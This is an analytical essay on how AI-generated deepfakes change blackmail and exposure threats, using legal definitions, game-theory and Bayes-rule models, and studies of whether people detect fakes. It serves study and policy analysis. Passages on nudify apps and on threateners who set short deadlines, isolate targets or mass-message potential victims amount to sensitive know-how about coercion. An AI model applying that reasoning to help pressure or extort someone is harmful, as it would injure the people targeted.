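# Fabricated compromising material and the power of threats to expose people

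## How exposure threats work and why deepfakes could strengthen or weaken them

Blackmail is the crime of demanding money or some other favor under a threat, most often a threat to reveal something damaging. For most of its history, blackmailers needed something to reveal, such as a letter or photograph, or at least a plausible rumor. AI tools can now produce convincing fake pictures, videos, voice recordings and documents about almost anyone. Some people who study the subject expect this to increase blackmail, because even people with no secrets can now be threatened. Others expect blackmail to lose much of its force, because victims can claim that real evidence is fake.

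Suppose a school principal receives a recording in which she appears to offer a parent a place for his child in return for cash. The sender wants $5,000, or the recording goes to the school board. If it is genuine and comes out, her best hope is to say that someone made it with a computer. If the conversation never took place, she has to convince the board of that, possibly within a day or two and with little evidence beyond her word. In both cases the board has an incriminating recording and a principal who says it is fake. She knows whether it is real, but how much it can hurt her depends on what the board will believe.

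### Terms

An exposure threat is a threat to release damaging material about someone, the target, unless they pay or comply. The audience is whoever's reaction the target fears, such as a spouse, an employer, voters or a court.

Blackmail is the usual legal name for a threat to expose someone, though its definition varies by jurisdiction. American law generally treats blackmail as a crime of information, a threat to do something that would embarrass a person or cost them money. The offense is broader in England and Wales, where it covers any "unwarranted demand with menaces" made for gain or to cause loss. Extortion means taking something from a person by threatening future harm of any kind, and some statutes combine it with blackmail. Sextortion is extortion by threatening to release sexual images, real or fabricated. Kompromat, the Russian word for compromising material, means true or false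 material that would damage a person if released. People use the word mainly about politics, where the demand may be for obedience rather than money.

A threat to spread a damaging lie is still blackmail in the ordinary sense of the word. Legal scholars have long argued over why blackmail with true information should be a crime, since it is often lawful both to reveal a discreditable fact about someone and to ask them for money. This puzzle mostly disappears when the material is forged, because publishing a damaging falsehood about a private person is normally a legal wrong in itself.

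A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. The word comes from the website Reddit, where in late 2017 users began sharing pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Fabricated material is a wider category that covers any compromising material showing something that did not happen, including a letter forged by hand.

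### What a target weighs before paying

Calling a blackmail threat "credible" can mean several things, and deepfakes do not affect them all in the same way.

The credibility of the material is how likely the audience thinks it is to be genuine. A stranger might send the principal a clumsy fake recording of her in somebody else's accent. He may well post it if she refuses to pay and keep his word if she pays, but nobody who hears it will believe it is genuine.

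A threat's credibility is the target's estimate of the probability that refusing will lead to release. Suppose the sender is the parent who paid the bribe. The recording is real, the board would believe it, and he would be glad for it to stay secret permanently. But releasing it would expose him too, so the target may reasonably guess that he is bluffing.

The credibility of the promise is the probability, again as the target sees it, that payment prevents release. This can be low even when the threatener has a genuine recording and nothing to lose. He would publish if she refused, and everyone would believe the recording, but he can keep a copy and demand more money next month. Forgery makes this problem worse. Destroying the last copy of a genuine recording at least ends the matter, but a forger can make another fake, and so can anybody else with the same software. Deleting a forged file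 therefore gives the target almost no protection, and paying the threatener can stop only him.

A release can also do residual harm, which is damage that occurs even when the audience knows or suspects that the material is fake. A fabricated sexual image can humiliate the person in it whether or not it fools anyone. In other cases, people act on a mere suspicion because they lose little by doing so. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) imagined a rival who releases a compromising video of a top sports prospect just as the professional draft begins, leading cautious teams to pick someone else. By the time people come to doubt the video, the draft is over and the player may have lost millions of dollars. Employers with plenty of applicants are in a similar position, since calling the next applicant is easier than investigating a video.

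Some arithmetic shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that release would cost the principal $100,000 if the board were certain that the recording was real, and $20,000 in trouble and legal fees if they were certain that it was fake. If they think the two equally likely, put the harm midway, at $60,000. Suppose also that she expects release with a probability of 80 percent if she refuses and 30 percent if she pays. Payment then lowers the chance of release by 50 percentage points, and it is worth at most $30,000 to her. In symbols, let *c*, *t* and *p* stand for the credibility of the material, the threat and the promise, *B* for the harm if the audience fully believes the material, and *R* for the residual harm. The most she should pay is

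(*t* + *p* − 1) × (*cB* + (1 − *c*)*R*).

If the board is instead 90 percent sure that the recording is fake, the harm falls to $28,000 and the most she should pay falls to $14,000, which is still a good return on a forgery that hardly anyone believes. If she thinks release is equally likely whether or not she pays, paying is worth nothing to her, however damaging the recording. This calculation is idealized in at least two ways. The target has to guess *c*, because it depends on what other people believe, and a frightened person with a deadline may pay for a worthless promise.

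### The prediction that anyone can become a target

Chesney and Citron warned that blackmailers might use deepfakes even against people who ordinarily have "little or nothing to fear". A target may give in because she doubts she can prove the recording false, or because she expects to prove it too late or to too few of the people who saw it. The blackmailer could demand money, business secrets or nude images. If the target sends nude images, a blackmailer who started with a forged picture then has real ones. Chesney and Citron expected most victims of fake sex videos to be women, as with earlier forms of online sexual abuse.

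Chesney and Citron relied on research about social media to support their worry that corrections don't reach people who have seen a falsehood. In a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, users were 70 percent more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news. In a study of Facebook users, people who had consumed a false story almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it. Both studies concern news that circulates widely, though, and an exposure threat may name a much smaller audience, such as a family or a workplace, where the target can speak to people directly. A small audience can also put the target at a disadvantage, because detection software on a large platform doesn't help when a threatener emails a file to one employer. Chesney and Citron conceded that such software might not protect people against this narrow distribution.

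An innocent target can also go to the police or warn her employer in advance without confessing to anything, whereas someone with a real secret risks revealing it by doing so. That should make innocent targets harder to coerce on average. This advantage may be small where shame keeps people quiet. A teenager threatened with a fake nude of herself may find it as hard to tell her parents as if the picture were real.

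When the article appeared, this was partly a forecast, because a good forgery still took work. *Deep Fakes* describes a New York Times reporter who put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the video was only semi-realistic, and he needed help from someone with experience to make a realistic one. But in December 2025, a computer scientist who researches deepfakes wrote in Fortune (2025) that just about anyone can make a deepfake video. The Fortune article cites the security firm DeepStrike's estimate that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025.

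The change is plainest in sexual images. "Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes or sexual videos. Apple and Google both ban them from their app stores, but Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), published in October, reports that four test accounts investigators set up for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 such apps. Parental controls did not stop the accounts from downloading dozens of them. An earlier search in 2026 had found about 38, according to Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout Tools* (2026) summarizes a November investigation by the magazine WIRED, which found more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday services but concealed sexual deepfake generators.

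The size of the trade is harder to establish. The Tech Transparency Project attributes 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue to the 135 apps in its count. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis and Lakatos, 2025) estimates that the whole nudifier economy is worth up to $36 million a year. Most likely, many of the apps in the larger count do other things too, and its totals include customers who never made a fake nude. The evidence on access is firmer, and access is what matters for blackmail, because a child with a phone can now get an app that fabricates compromising material. The rest of the crime has not become easier in the same way. A threatener still has to frighten the target, collect the money without leading the police to himself, and decide whether to carry out the threat if she refuses.

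### The prediction that doubt protects the guilty

At the end of the same survey of harms, Chesney and Citron described an opposite effect, which they named the liar's dividend. This is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine material fake. A liar could also forge material that seems to contradict the accusation, but they considered this high-risk wherever someone has the skill to expose the forgery. A bare denial is much easier. It also becomes more plausible as people learn what forgers can do and start to distrust real videos too, so the dividend grows, in their words, "in proportion to success in educating the public". They expected people who already want an excuse to disbelieve an accusation to strengthen the effect.

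People can cast doubt on real material without AI. Chesney and Citron write that before Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, his team had planted false documents in its own systems to make people distrust any leak. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year* that simply denying a scandal helps politicians against written accounts of it but mostly not against video.

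Chesney and Citron discuss the liar's dividend in terms of public accountability, but the idea extends easily to blackmail. The power of a threat to publish depends on how much publication would harm the target, so a target who could convincingly deny the material afterwards has less reason to pay beforehand. Blackmail inflation generalizes this idea. Once fakes are plentiful, genuine compromising material loses value, much as money does when a government prints too much of it. In its simplest form, the idea assumes that the audience cannot tell real material from fake and has no other evidence to judge by.

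That is a lot to assume, because real events tend to leave other traces. If the principal did take the bribe, there may be a bank withdrawal, a text message arranging the meeting, or a secretary who remembers the parent's visit, and calling the recording a deepfake doesn't discredit any of that evidence. Some audiences also won't ask for forensic proof that a recording is real, such as a husband who has suspected the affair it shows for a year.

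### Why both predictions can be true

The two predictions can both be true, because one concerns how many people a threatener can threaten and the other concerns how much leverage each genuine secret provides. Suppose audiences come to give any damning recording an even chance of being real. Someone with a genuine secret would be better off, since the same recording would once have convinced nearly everyone, but someone with nothing to hide would be worse off, since few people could previously have produced such a recording of her.

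Deepfakes could raise or lower the total amount that blackmailers can extract. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 50 have a secret on tape that each would pay $10,000 to keep quiet. Blackmailers can extract at most $500,000. If forgery becomes cheap and the resulting doubt cuts the value of a real tape to $4,000, they can extract only $200,000 from those 50, but the other 950 adults become possible targets. If each of the 950 would pay $500 to avoid trouble, they add $475,000 and the total rises to $675,000. If each would pay only $200, they add $190,000 and the total falls to $390,000. Real tapes lose the same value in both cases, so whether the total rises or falls depends on how much innocent people would pay to suppress a forgery. Either way, they now bear a large part of the cost.

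The predictions do conflict at the extremes. If audiences stopped believing recordings altogether, the guilty could deny everything and the innocent would have only residual harm to fear. If audiences kept believing whatever they saw, forgeries would make very powerful threats and denial would be useless. But one target can face several audiences that judge the same recording differently. A school board without phone records or expert witnesses might decide not to renew the principal's contract, months before a court with both clears her completely.

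## What theory predicts when compromising material can be forged

### Blackmail theory before deepfakes

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, analyzed threats as a simple game in which the target chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the outcome or punish. He first presented the analysis in a 1959 lecture. He was as interested in diplomacy as in crime, and regarded blackmail and deterrence as two names for coercion by threat.

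In a game like this, a threat works if the target thinks punishment is likely enough, and the smaller the demand, the less likely punishment has to seem. The school principal's blackmailer wants $5,000, and release of the recording would cost the principal $60,000 if the board thought it equally likely to be real or fake. If paying were certain to prevent release, it would be the cheaper choice whenever she thought the chance of release after a refusal was above one in twelve.

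The threatener does have to be somewhat convincing. Ellsberg saw that this is difficult because carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener, and publishing the recording after the target has refused won't get him the money. Ellsberg listed four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, for example by scheduling an email to the school board that he can't cancel. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down. He can leave the target unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or he can appear irrational.

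A threatener with many targets has a further reason to punish those who refuse. Dal Bó and two co-authors modeled a corrupt judge who gives unduly harsh sentences to defendants who don't bribe him, so that later defendants will take the threat seriously. A blackmailer could build the same kind of reputation if later targets hear what he did to earlier ones and know he is the same person.

Forgery makes it less risky for some threateners to carry out their threats, because a stranger who forges the tape doesn't appear in it, unlike the parent who paid the bribe. The forger still has to worry about the police. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economics writer Tim Harford, describes an argument by the judge Richard Posner that a victim who is not a criminal has a powerful counterthreat. She can report the blackmail at once, and the blackmailer then risks a longer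 sentence if he carries out his threat. This counterthreat is weaker against a blackmailer the police cannot find.

Ellsberg's problem was how to make a target believe the threat. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, deals with the promise that comes with it, which is to leave the target alone after she pays. The blackmailer cannot commit himself to keeping that promise, but Leppämäki's model, which follows the two over time, has an equilibrium in which he still gets money. The target has to keep giving him a reason to stay silent, so the predicted payment is a "blackmail premium" that compensates him for not taking the money and revealing the information anyway.

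### A simple model of when a target pays

The formula from the principal's case is easier to work with in a slightly rearranged form. It is an illustration, and does not come from Ellsberg, Leppämäki or any other published work. Let *r* be the target's estimate of the chance of release if she refuses, and *s* her estimate of the chance of release if she pays. Let *q* be the credibility of the material, *S* the residual harm, which she suffers whatever the audience believes, and *L* the additional loss if the audience believes the material. A target who wants to keep her expected losses as low as possible gives in when the demand is below

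(*r* − *s*)(*qL* + *S*).

In an invented example, *L* is $100,000, *S* is $10,000, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2. Before forgery is common, the audience thinks a recording of a real secret is 80 percent likely to be genuine, and the target will pay up to 0.3 × $90,000, or $27,000. Once people know about deepfakes, they think the same recording is only 40 percent likely to be genuine, and the most she will pay falls to $15,000. But a blackmailer can now also get up to $9,000 from an innocent person by threatening to release a forgery that the audience thinks is 20 percent likely to be genuine. Residual harm alone accounts for $3,000 of that amount.

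Each secret is now worth $12,000 less to blackmailers, but each innocent person they can reach adds $9,000. Their total leverage therefore rises if they can threaten more than four innocent people for every three with secrets. For most kinds of secret, the ratio of innocent people to guilty ones is far higher than that.

The formula gives the most a target would pay. The blackmailer may ask for a different amount, because he has to guess *L* and *S*. The formula also attributes all of *qL* to the release, although some of the audience may already have suspected her. Finally, the values of *q* were assumed. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out what values the audience should use.

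### How much an audience should believe

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The revision depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 school principals, 10 percent have taken a bribe. For each of these 1,000, there is a 10 percent chance that a genuine recording of the bribe surfaces, which gives 100 genuine recordings. For each of the 9,000 honest principals, there is a 0.1 percent chance that a forged recording surfaces, which gives nine forgeries. A school board that receives a recording and knows nothing else should be about 92 percent sure that it is genuine, since 100 of the 109 recordings are. If forgery becomes easy and the chance of a forged recording rises to 5 percent, there are still 100 genuine recordings but 450 forgeries, and the board should be only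 about 18 percent sure.

In symbols, if *a* is the probability that the act happened before anyone sees a recording, *h* the chance that a recording surfaces if it did, and *f* the chance that one surfaces if it did not, then

*q* = *ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The next table shows what this does to the most a target would pay, with *L*, *S*, *r* and *s* as before.

| Chance that a recording surfaces without the act | Forgeries for every 100 genuine recordings | Belief that a recording is genuine | Most a target would pay |
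|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 92% | $30,500 |
| 1% | 90 | 53% | $18,800 |
| 5% | 450 | 18% | $8,500 |
| 10% | 900 | 10% | $6,000 |

In the last row, the board is 10 percent sure of the principal's guilt, the same as before the recording arrived, so the recording gave it no information. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), by the philosopher Don Fallis, similarly argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), which describes Fallis's work, explains that people have trusted video partly because faking it took a lot of time and money. On this view, even a genuine video is weaker evidence now that other people can make similar ones.

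The example assumes that forgers target only innocent people. If they choose targets without regard to guilt, they will sometimes forge a recording of a bribe that the principal really took, and the board should put the probability of her guilt at 24 percent instead of 18 percent.

A recording's effect also depends heavily on what the audience already believed about the target. At the 5 percent forgery rate, a board that thought a bribe 1 percent likely would raise its estimate to only 2 percent after hearing a recording, while a board that thought it 50 percent likely would go to 67 percent. A forger should therefore do best against people who are already under suspicion, or with an accusation that fits what the audience already thinks of the target. This is also why a real secret might keep a credibility of 40 percent while a forgery about an innocent person gets 20, since people who have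 done something have often aroused some suspicion. The same kind of recording would produce those two figures if the audience had put the chance of guilt at 25 percent for the first person and 11 percent for the second.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use Bayes' rule to quantify the liar's dividend for political recordings that pass a deepfake detector. In their example, three in ten recordings in circulation are synthetic, and the detector catches 70 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. A recording that passes is then 88 percent likely to be genuine. They define the liar's dividend as the remaining 12 percent, the deniability a politician has when a recording is genuine. If the detector catches 90 percent of fakes, the dividend falls to 4 percent.

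The chance that a recording is genuine is much higher here than the principal's 18 percent, mainly because the starting ratio of genuine recordings to fakes is different. In their example, genuine recordings outnumber fakes by more than two to one even before the detector removes any fakes, while in hers there are four and a half fakes for every genuine recording. Blackmail depends on the ratio for the particular kind of material involved, which may be very different from the ratio for political clips.

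### Whether genuine secrets lose their value

The arithmetic supports the idea of blackmail inflation only if audiences cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings, know roughly how common fakes are, and have no other evidence about whether a recording is real.

Even an imperfect detector undoes much of the inflation. If software catches nine out of ten forgeries and never flags a genuine recording, the 450 forged recordings of principals shrink to 45. The board should then be 69 percent sure that a recording that passes is genuine, up from 18 percent without the software. Blackmailers with real tapes regain most of their leverage. The few forgers whose work passes also benefit, because the software has removed the worse fakes that were making everyone suspicious. Darapaneni and colleagues expect detectors to keep falling behind the systems that generate fakes, in which case this protection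 for genuine material would wear off. Some audiences will also never use a detector.

*q* depends on how common the audience thinks fakes are, whatever the true number is. If forgeries become common while the board still believes they are rare, it will be 92 percent sure of recordings that are genuine only 18 percent of the time. Genuine secrets then keep their full value, and forgeries are worth just as much. Blackmailers do best in this period, after the tools have spread but before audiences have adjusted. People who have heard a great deal about deepfakes may instead overestimate how common they are, which helps guilty targets by casting doubt on genuine recordings.

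Audiences may also fail to update their beliefs according to Bayes' rule, however good their information is. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their model. They cite evidence that fabricated news persuades few people, because most of those who see it already agree with it, and suggest that the main harm of fakes may be to give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine material. If so, a politician's supporters will accept a denial that opponents reject, and a tape's value for blackmail depends on whose opinion the target cares about.

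*Deep Fakes* describes a counterexample from 2018. Someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fakes in circulation even though they were of poor quality, the original was easy to find, and journalists quickly debunked the forgery. Few blackmail targets could prove a forgery false so easily. The experiments on belief in fakes are better evidence than one anecdote, but the case does show that available proof is not enough if people don't look at it.

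Something like blackmail inflation has already happened in Russian politics, without AI. Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, cite Ledeneva's work on kompromat in 1990s Russia. Politicians released damaging information about their opponents so often that it lost value through oversupply, and voters eventually stopped reacting to all but the most scandalous revelations.

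But the process may be different. If voters had mainly come to doubt that the material was genuine, the wildest stories should have lost at least as much of their effect as the mild ones. The worst revelations still worked, which suggests that voters had become used to ordinary corruption. In the model, this lowers *L*, the loss if the audience believes the material, and *q* need not change. Voters also had years of campaigns in which to learn, whereas a husband who receives a recording of his wife has probably never received one before.

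Blackmail inflation depends most heavily on the assumption that there is no other evidence to check the material against. Suppose the board can check the principal's bank records, and that half of the principals who took a bribe, and 2 percent of those who did not, made a cash deposit that fits the recording. Of the 550 recordings, 50 genuine ones and nine forged ones then have a matching deposit, and the board should be 85 percent sure of those. It should be only 10 percent sure of the rest. A guilty principal with a matching deposit is about as vulnerable as she was before deepfakes, while an innocent one without a deposit is safer than she would be if the board had only the recording.

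*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that deepfakes look much less worrying once we recognize how far social norms support our trust in recordings, and notes that photographic manipulation has a long history. If people believe a recording partly because of who supplied it and what would happen to that person for lying, many anonymous fakes need not ruin the credibility of a tape made by the target's own secretary. This helps a blackmailer only if he is willing to be identified or can name a trusted witness. An anonymous blackmailer can offer only the file itself, which people have less reason to believe once such files can be forged.

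Blackmail inflation should therefore be strongest for secrets that leave no other trace, such as a racist remark in a private conversation, when an anonymous person reveals them to an audience that has heard a lot about deepfakes. It should be weak for bribes, long affairs and anything else that involves payments, travel or other people. A forger can fake text messages to go with a fake recording, but faking a deposit in the bank's own records is much harder. Scottish criminal courts already require independent corroboration of crucial facts, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes, but an employer or spouse can act on much less.

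### When forgers stop

So far we have taken the number of forgeries as given, but forgers decide how many to make. The less it costs to deceive people, the more deception we should expect. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) describes a model by the economist Navin Kartik in which one player pays a cost to misrepresent what he knows, and the amount of deception in equilibrium depends on that cost.

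Suppose there is no residual harm, so *S* is zero. With *L* at $100,000 and *r* − *s* at 0.3, a target will pay at most $30,000 × *q*. Suppose also that each attempt costs the forger $6,000, counting his time, the trouble of collecting the money and the risk of prison. Forging is then worthwhile as long as *q*, the chance audiences give such recordings of being genuine, is above 20 percent. As more people forge recordings, *q* falls, and once it reaches 20 percent nobody gains by making another. Dilution therefore stops before genuine recordings become worthless, though they are worth less than before. If the cost of an attempt drops to $3,000, forgers continue until *q* is 10 percent.

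Forgers deplete an audience's trust much as people deplete the fish in a lake where anyone may fish. Each forger uses up a little trust and has no reason to care about the effect on everyone else, so forgery continues until there is no profit left. Blackmailers with genuine material also lose from this and would be better off if forgery stayed difficult.

Now suppose that the forged material is a sexual image and *S* is $40,000. Even if everyone knows that the image is fake, the target will pay up to 0.3 × $40,000, or $12,000, to keep it from circulating. That is twice the higher figure for the cost of an attempt. Forging another image remains profitable however many circulate and however little anyone believes them, so dilution no longer limits itself. A woman who convinces everyone that a genuine nude is fake also still suffers the $40,000 of harm from having it passed around.

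Warning the public about deepfakes should therefore do more against forged bribes than against forged nudes. The warning lowers *q*, but a threat that rests on *S* barely depends on *q*. Weakening that threat would require lowering *S*, which could happen if people came to see circulating such an image as shameful for the sender rather than for the person in it. *S* could also fall if fake nudes became so common that nobody paid attention to them. But a flood of images might instead increase the humiliation, and the model does not predict which would happen. *Deep Fakes* cites research showing that people credit and remember negative information far more than positive information, which suggests that some harm will persist.

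Even when *S* is zero, the self-limiting argument is incomplete because it covers only forgeries made for blackmail. People also make fakes for jokes, pornography, political campaigns and revenge, and will keep doing so even if blackmail becomes unprofitable. These fakes also make audiences more suspicious, so genuine material could lose more value than the model implies.

### Why payment buys less silence

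Paying one forger does nothing to stop the others. If there is a chance *b* that some other person will release equivalent material whatever the principal does, her payment matters only in the remaining cases. The most she should pay becomes

(1 − *b*)(*r* − *s*)(*qL* + *S*),

assuming that the two releases are independent and that a second one adds no further harm. With *b* at 0.5, the $9,000 forgery is worth only $4,500 to the person threatening her.

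The same threatener can also come back, as in Leppämäki's model, and forgery probably makes him less reliable. A blackmailer with one genuine tape loses his source of income when he publishes it, so he has a reason to stay quiet as long as he expects further payments. A forger loses less by publishing, since he can fabricate something new about the target and try again. If this raises her estimate of *s* from 0.2 to 0.4, the most she should pay to stop the forgery falls from $9,000 to $3,000, before counting what anyone else might do.

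Yerokhin (2011), in *The social cost of blackmail*, treats the blackmailer as a monopolist who sells the suppression of information. He doesn't know exactly what silence is worth to the victim, and he demands more than is best for society. Forgery ends the monopoly because anyone can now make a similar threat. The victim then has to buy silence from every blackmailer, since a discount from one is no use if another publishes. Competition therefore doesn't help the victim the way it normally helps buyers, who can choose the cheapest seller. A victim who understands this has a good reason to pay none of the blackmailers.

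Political kompromat has a similar problem. In Hübert and Little's model, a ruler holds compromising material on a subordinate, such as the head of the secret police, and threatens to release it if he seems to be lying. Both can benefit, because the ruler gets honest reports and the subordinate gets a job he might not otherwise be trusted with. But the material can also leak when he has done nothing wrong. That risk makes the job worth less to him, and there may be no wage that both sides would accept. Hübert and Little do not model forgery, but a rival who can fabricate equally damaging material at any time would have much the same effect as a leak, because obedience would no longer give the subordinate much protection.

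This is a stronger reason to expect forged blackmail to fail than the argument from doubt. It applies even if audiences believe everything they see, because other people can also make a believable forgery. But it is weaker when the threat comes from a particular person with a particular motive, such as a former boyfriend or a rival for a promotion. If few other people want to harm the target, *b* is small, and settling with that person may be worth something. The argument is weakest for genuine material held by someone the target trusts to destroy it. This is the case where payment is most effective at preventing exposure and where deepfakes have changed the least.

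### Targets who do not calculate

An obvious objection is that nobody who has just received a fake nude of herself, with an hour to pay, would estimate *r* and *s*. Harford's column recounts a 1958 robbery in which an elderly woman put a glass on a bank counter and passed the teller a note saying that it contained acid. The teller could have reasoned that throwing acid would only gain the woman a longer prison sentence, and that she would probably leave if refused. But the teller gave her the money. When police arrested the woman at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water.

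That story is weaker support for the reply than it looks. Harford points out that the money was not the teller's own, so the teller lost little by handing it over, and that an elderly woman who robs banks has already shown herself to be unusual. Paying may have been sensible, which fits Ellsberg's observation that a threatener who seems irrational is more convincing. A blackmail target pays with her own money, so the case offers little evidence about whether fear would make her pay too much.

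Still, fear could greatly change the model's result. Suppose a target is certain that refusing means release, that paying means safety and that everyone will believe the forgery. Then *r* is 1, *s* is 0 and *q* is 1, and she will pay up to $110,000 to suppress the forgery, compared with $9,000 when she estimated the odds calmly. Ellsberg allowed for something like this, noting that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective and concluding that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully explain. The formula can therefore describe a frightened target only once someone knows what she believes, which makes it much less useful for predicting what she will do.

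Fear is a particular problem for blackmail inflation, because an audience's doubts reduce what a target will pay only if she expects them. A school board may be ready to dismiss a recording as fake, but a principal who assumes the worst will pay before the board hears it. Her blackmailer has good reason to set a short deadline and tell her not to talk to anyone, since a friend or a lawyer might help her judge her chances better.

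Cheap forgery also lets a threatener look for the people most likely to panic. If he sends forged images to 1,000 people and only five pay $1,000 each, he makes an average of $5 per message, which is profitable if the work is mostly automated, even though the other 995 reasoned correctly and refused. The model's average target may therefore be a poor guide to this kind of crime, and records of actual payments are a better one. But the quantities in the formula are still useful for advising someone who is about to pay. She may well keep her money if she learns that the board will probably doubt the recording and that the sender can make another one tomorrow.

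## Experiments on whether fabricated material is believed and does harm

Experiments can help to estimate two quantities in the model of when a target pays. One is *q*, the credibility of the material, which depends partly on whether audiences can tell fakes from real recordings. The other is *S*, the residual harm after audiences learn the truth. Researchers have studied both, mostly with videos of politicians and invented characters.

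### Believing fakes and doubting real recordings

Someone judging a recording can mistakenly accept a fake or reject a real one. Accepting fakes makes forgeries more useful to a blackmailer, while doubting real footage makes genuine secrets less useful. Accuracy scores often combine the two mistakes, which hides this difference. If half the recordings in a test are fake, a viewer who believes all of them and a viewer who believes none both score 50 percent.

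Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, measured how often people take a fake video for a real one and a real video for a fake. In one experiment, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute video in which a presenter explains viruses. Some saw the original recording, and others saw versions in which software had replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. The researchers then asked participants whether they thought the video had been digitally altered. When both face and voice were fake, 54 percent said yes, 18 percent said no and the rest didn't know. Among those who saw the original, only 14 percent said yes, but fewer than half (47 percent) said no, and 39 percent didn't know.

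Judgments this good would be of some use to a school board. In the earlier example where forgery is common, the board should be 18 percent sure that a recording is genuine. A board member who judged as well as these viewers and noticed no alteration should raise that to about 29 percent. But the fakes in the experiment were made with 2023 software, and he would probably learn less from looking at a recording if forgers used newer software.

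In a companion experiment, the researchers degraded the real recording. When they added a faint ghost image, 63 percent of viewers said the video was altered, and when they delayed the sound by a second, 41 percent did, compared with 10 percent for the clean version. These viewers were right, but a cheap phone or bad connection can also blur a picture or delay the sound. Secret recordings are often of poor quality, so this is a problem for blackmailers with genuine tapes.

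Suspicion had little effect on whether viewers accepted what the presenter told them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the message's credibility at 5.6 for the fully synthetic video and 6.2 for the original. This result may be a poor guide to fake confessions, because facts about measles are still true when a synthetic presenter recites them, while a fake confession may be the only evidence that anything happened.

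### How well people detect fakes

Recent tests have given conflicting results on whether people can recognize deepfakes. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (June 2026), 16.4 percent of participants correctly identified a deepfake after watching it, and 58.7 percent were convinced that synthetic videos were real. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those not at all familiar with them. But *Is this real?* reports that people distinguished real videos from deepfakes rather well, and better than a detection algorithm did.

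Differences in the quality of the fakes probably explain much of this. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an older study in which people detected 71 percent of lower-quality deepfakes but only 24 percent of high-quality ones. It also reports that people in earlier research recognized real videos as real only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so doubt about genuine footage is not new. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 percent of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, when guessing would have given 20 percent. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as those whose set included a deepfake.

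The principal's recording is audio, so listeners have no visual clues. In *Warning*, an older study of synthetic speech, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Groh and co-authors (2022) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants on real and fabricated political speeches. Participants found deepfakes harder to detect when the voice came from the latest text-to-speech software than when it came from a voice actor. Changing the proportion of fakes made little difference to how well participants distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones, so audiences may not get much better at spotting forgeries just by encountering more of them.

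What a fake shows can matter more than how well it is made. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) describes two experiments that Barari, Lucas and Munger ran in fall 2020 with a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the second, respondents had to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that 89 percent recognized the fake in which Donald Trump appeared to announce his resignation before the election, but only 21 percent recognized the one in which Hillary Clinton appeared to make an uncontroversial point about taxes. *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* likewise reports that people doubted a fake speech more because of what the politician said than because of technical glitches.

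This limits forgers, since compromising material has to be at least somewhat shocking. A bland fake would fool the school board more easily, but the principal wouldn't pay to suppress it.

People also tend to overrate their own judgment. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, describes work by Köbis and colleagues in which participants did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos but overestimated their ability. A board that trusts itself to recognize a fake recording is less likely to pay for an expert opinion.

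### Whether video persuades more than text

In their first experiment, Barari and colleagues tested whether deepfakes deceive people more than older kinds of lie. Respondents saw an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about candidates in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. For some, the feed also included an invented scandal about one candidate, Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of those who saw them, and the audio deceived 44 percent of those who heard it. The video made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the other versions did, but the difference was not significant, and ordinary attack ads hurt her about as much.

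This result may not apply to blackmail. The written version in this experiment was a news headline, which readers may trust because they assume a journalist checked it. Nobody has checked an anonymous email to the school board, and the board would probably ask for evidence, so a recording could add more to a blackmailer's accusation than it added to a headline about Warren. If the result did apply, deepfakes would change less than people expect, since blackmailers have always been able to invent a story and write it down.

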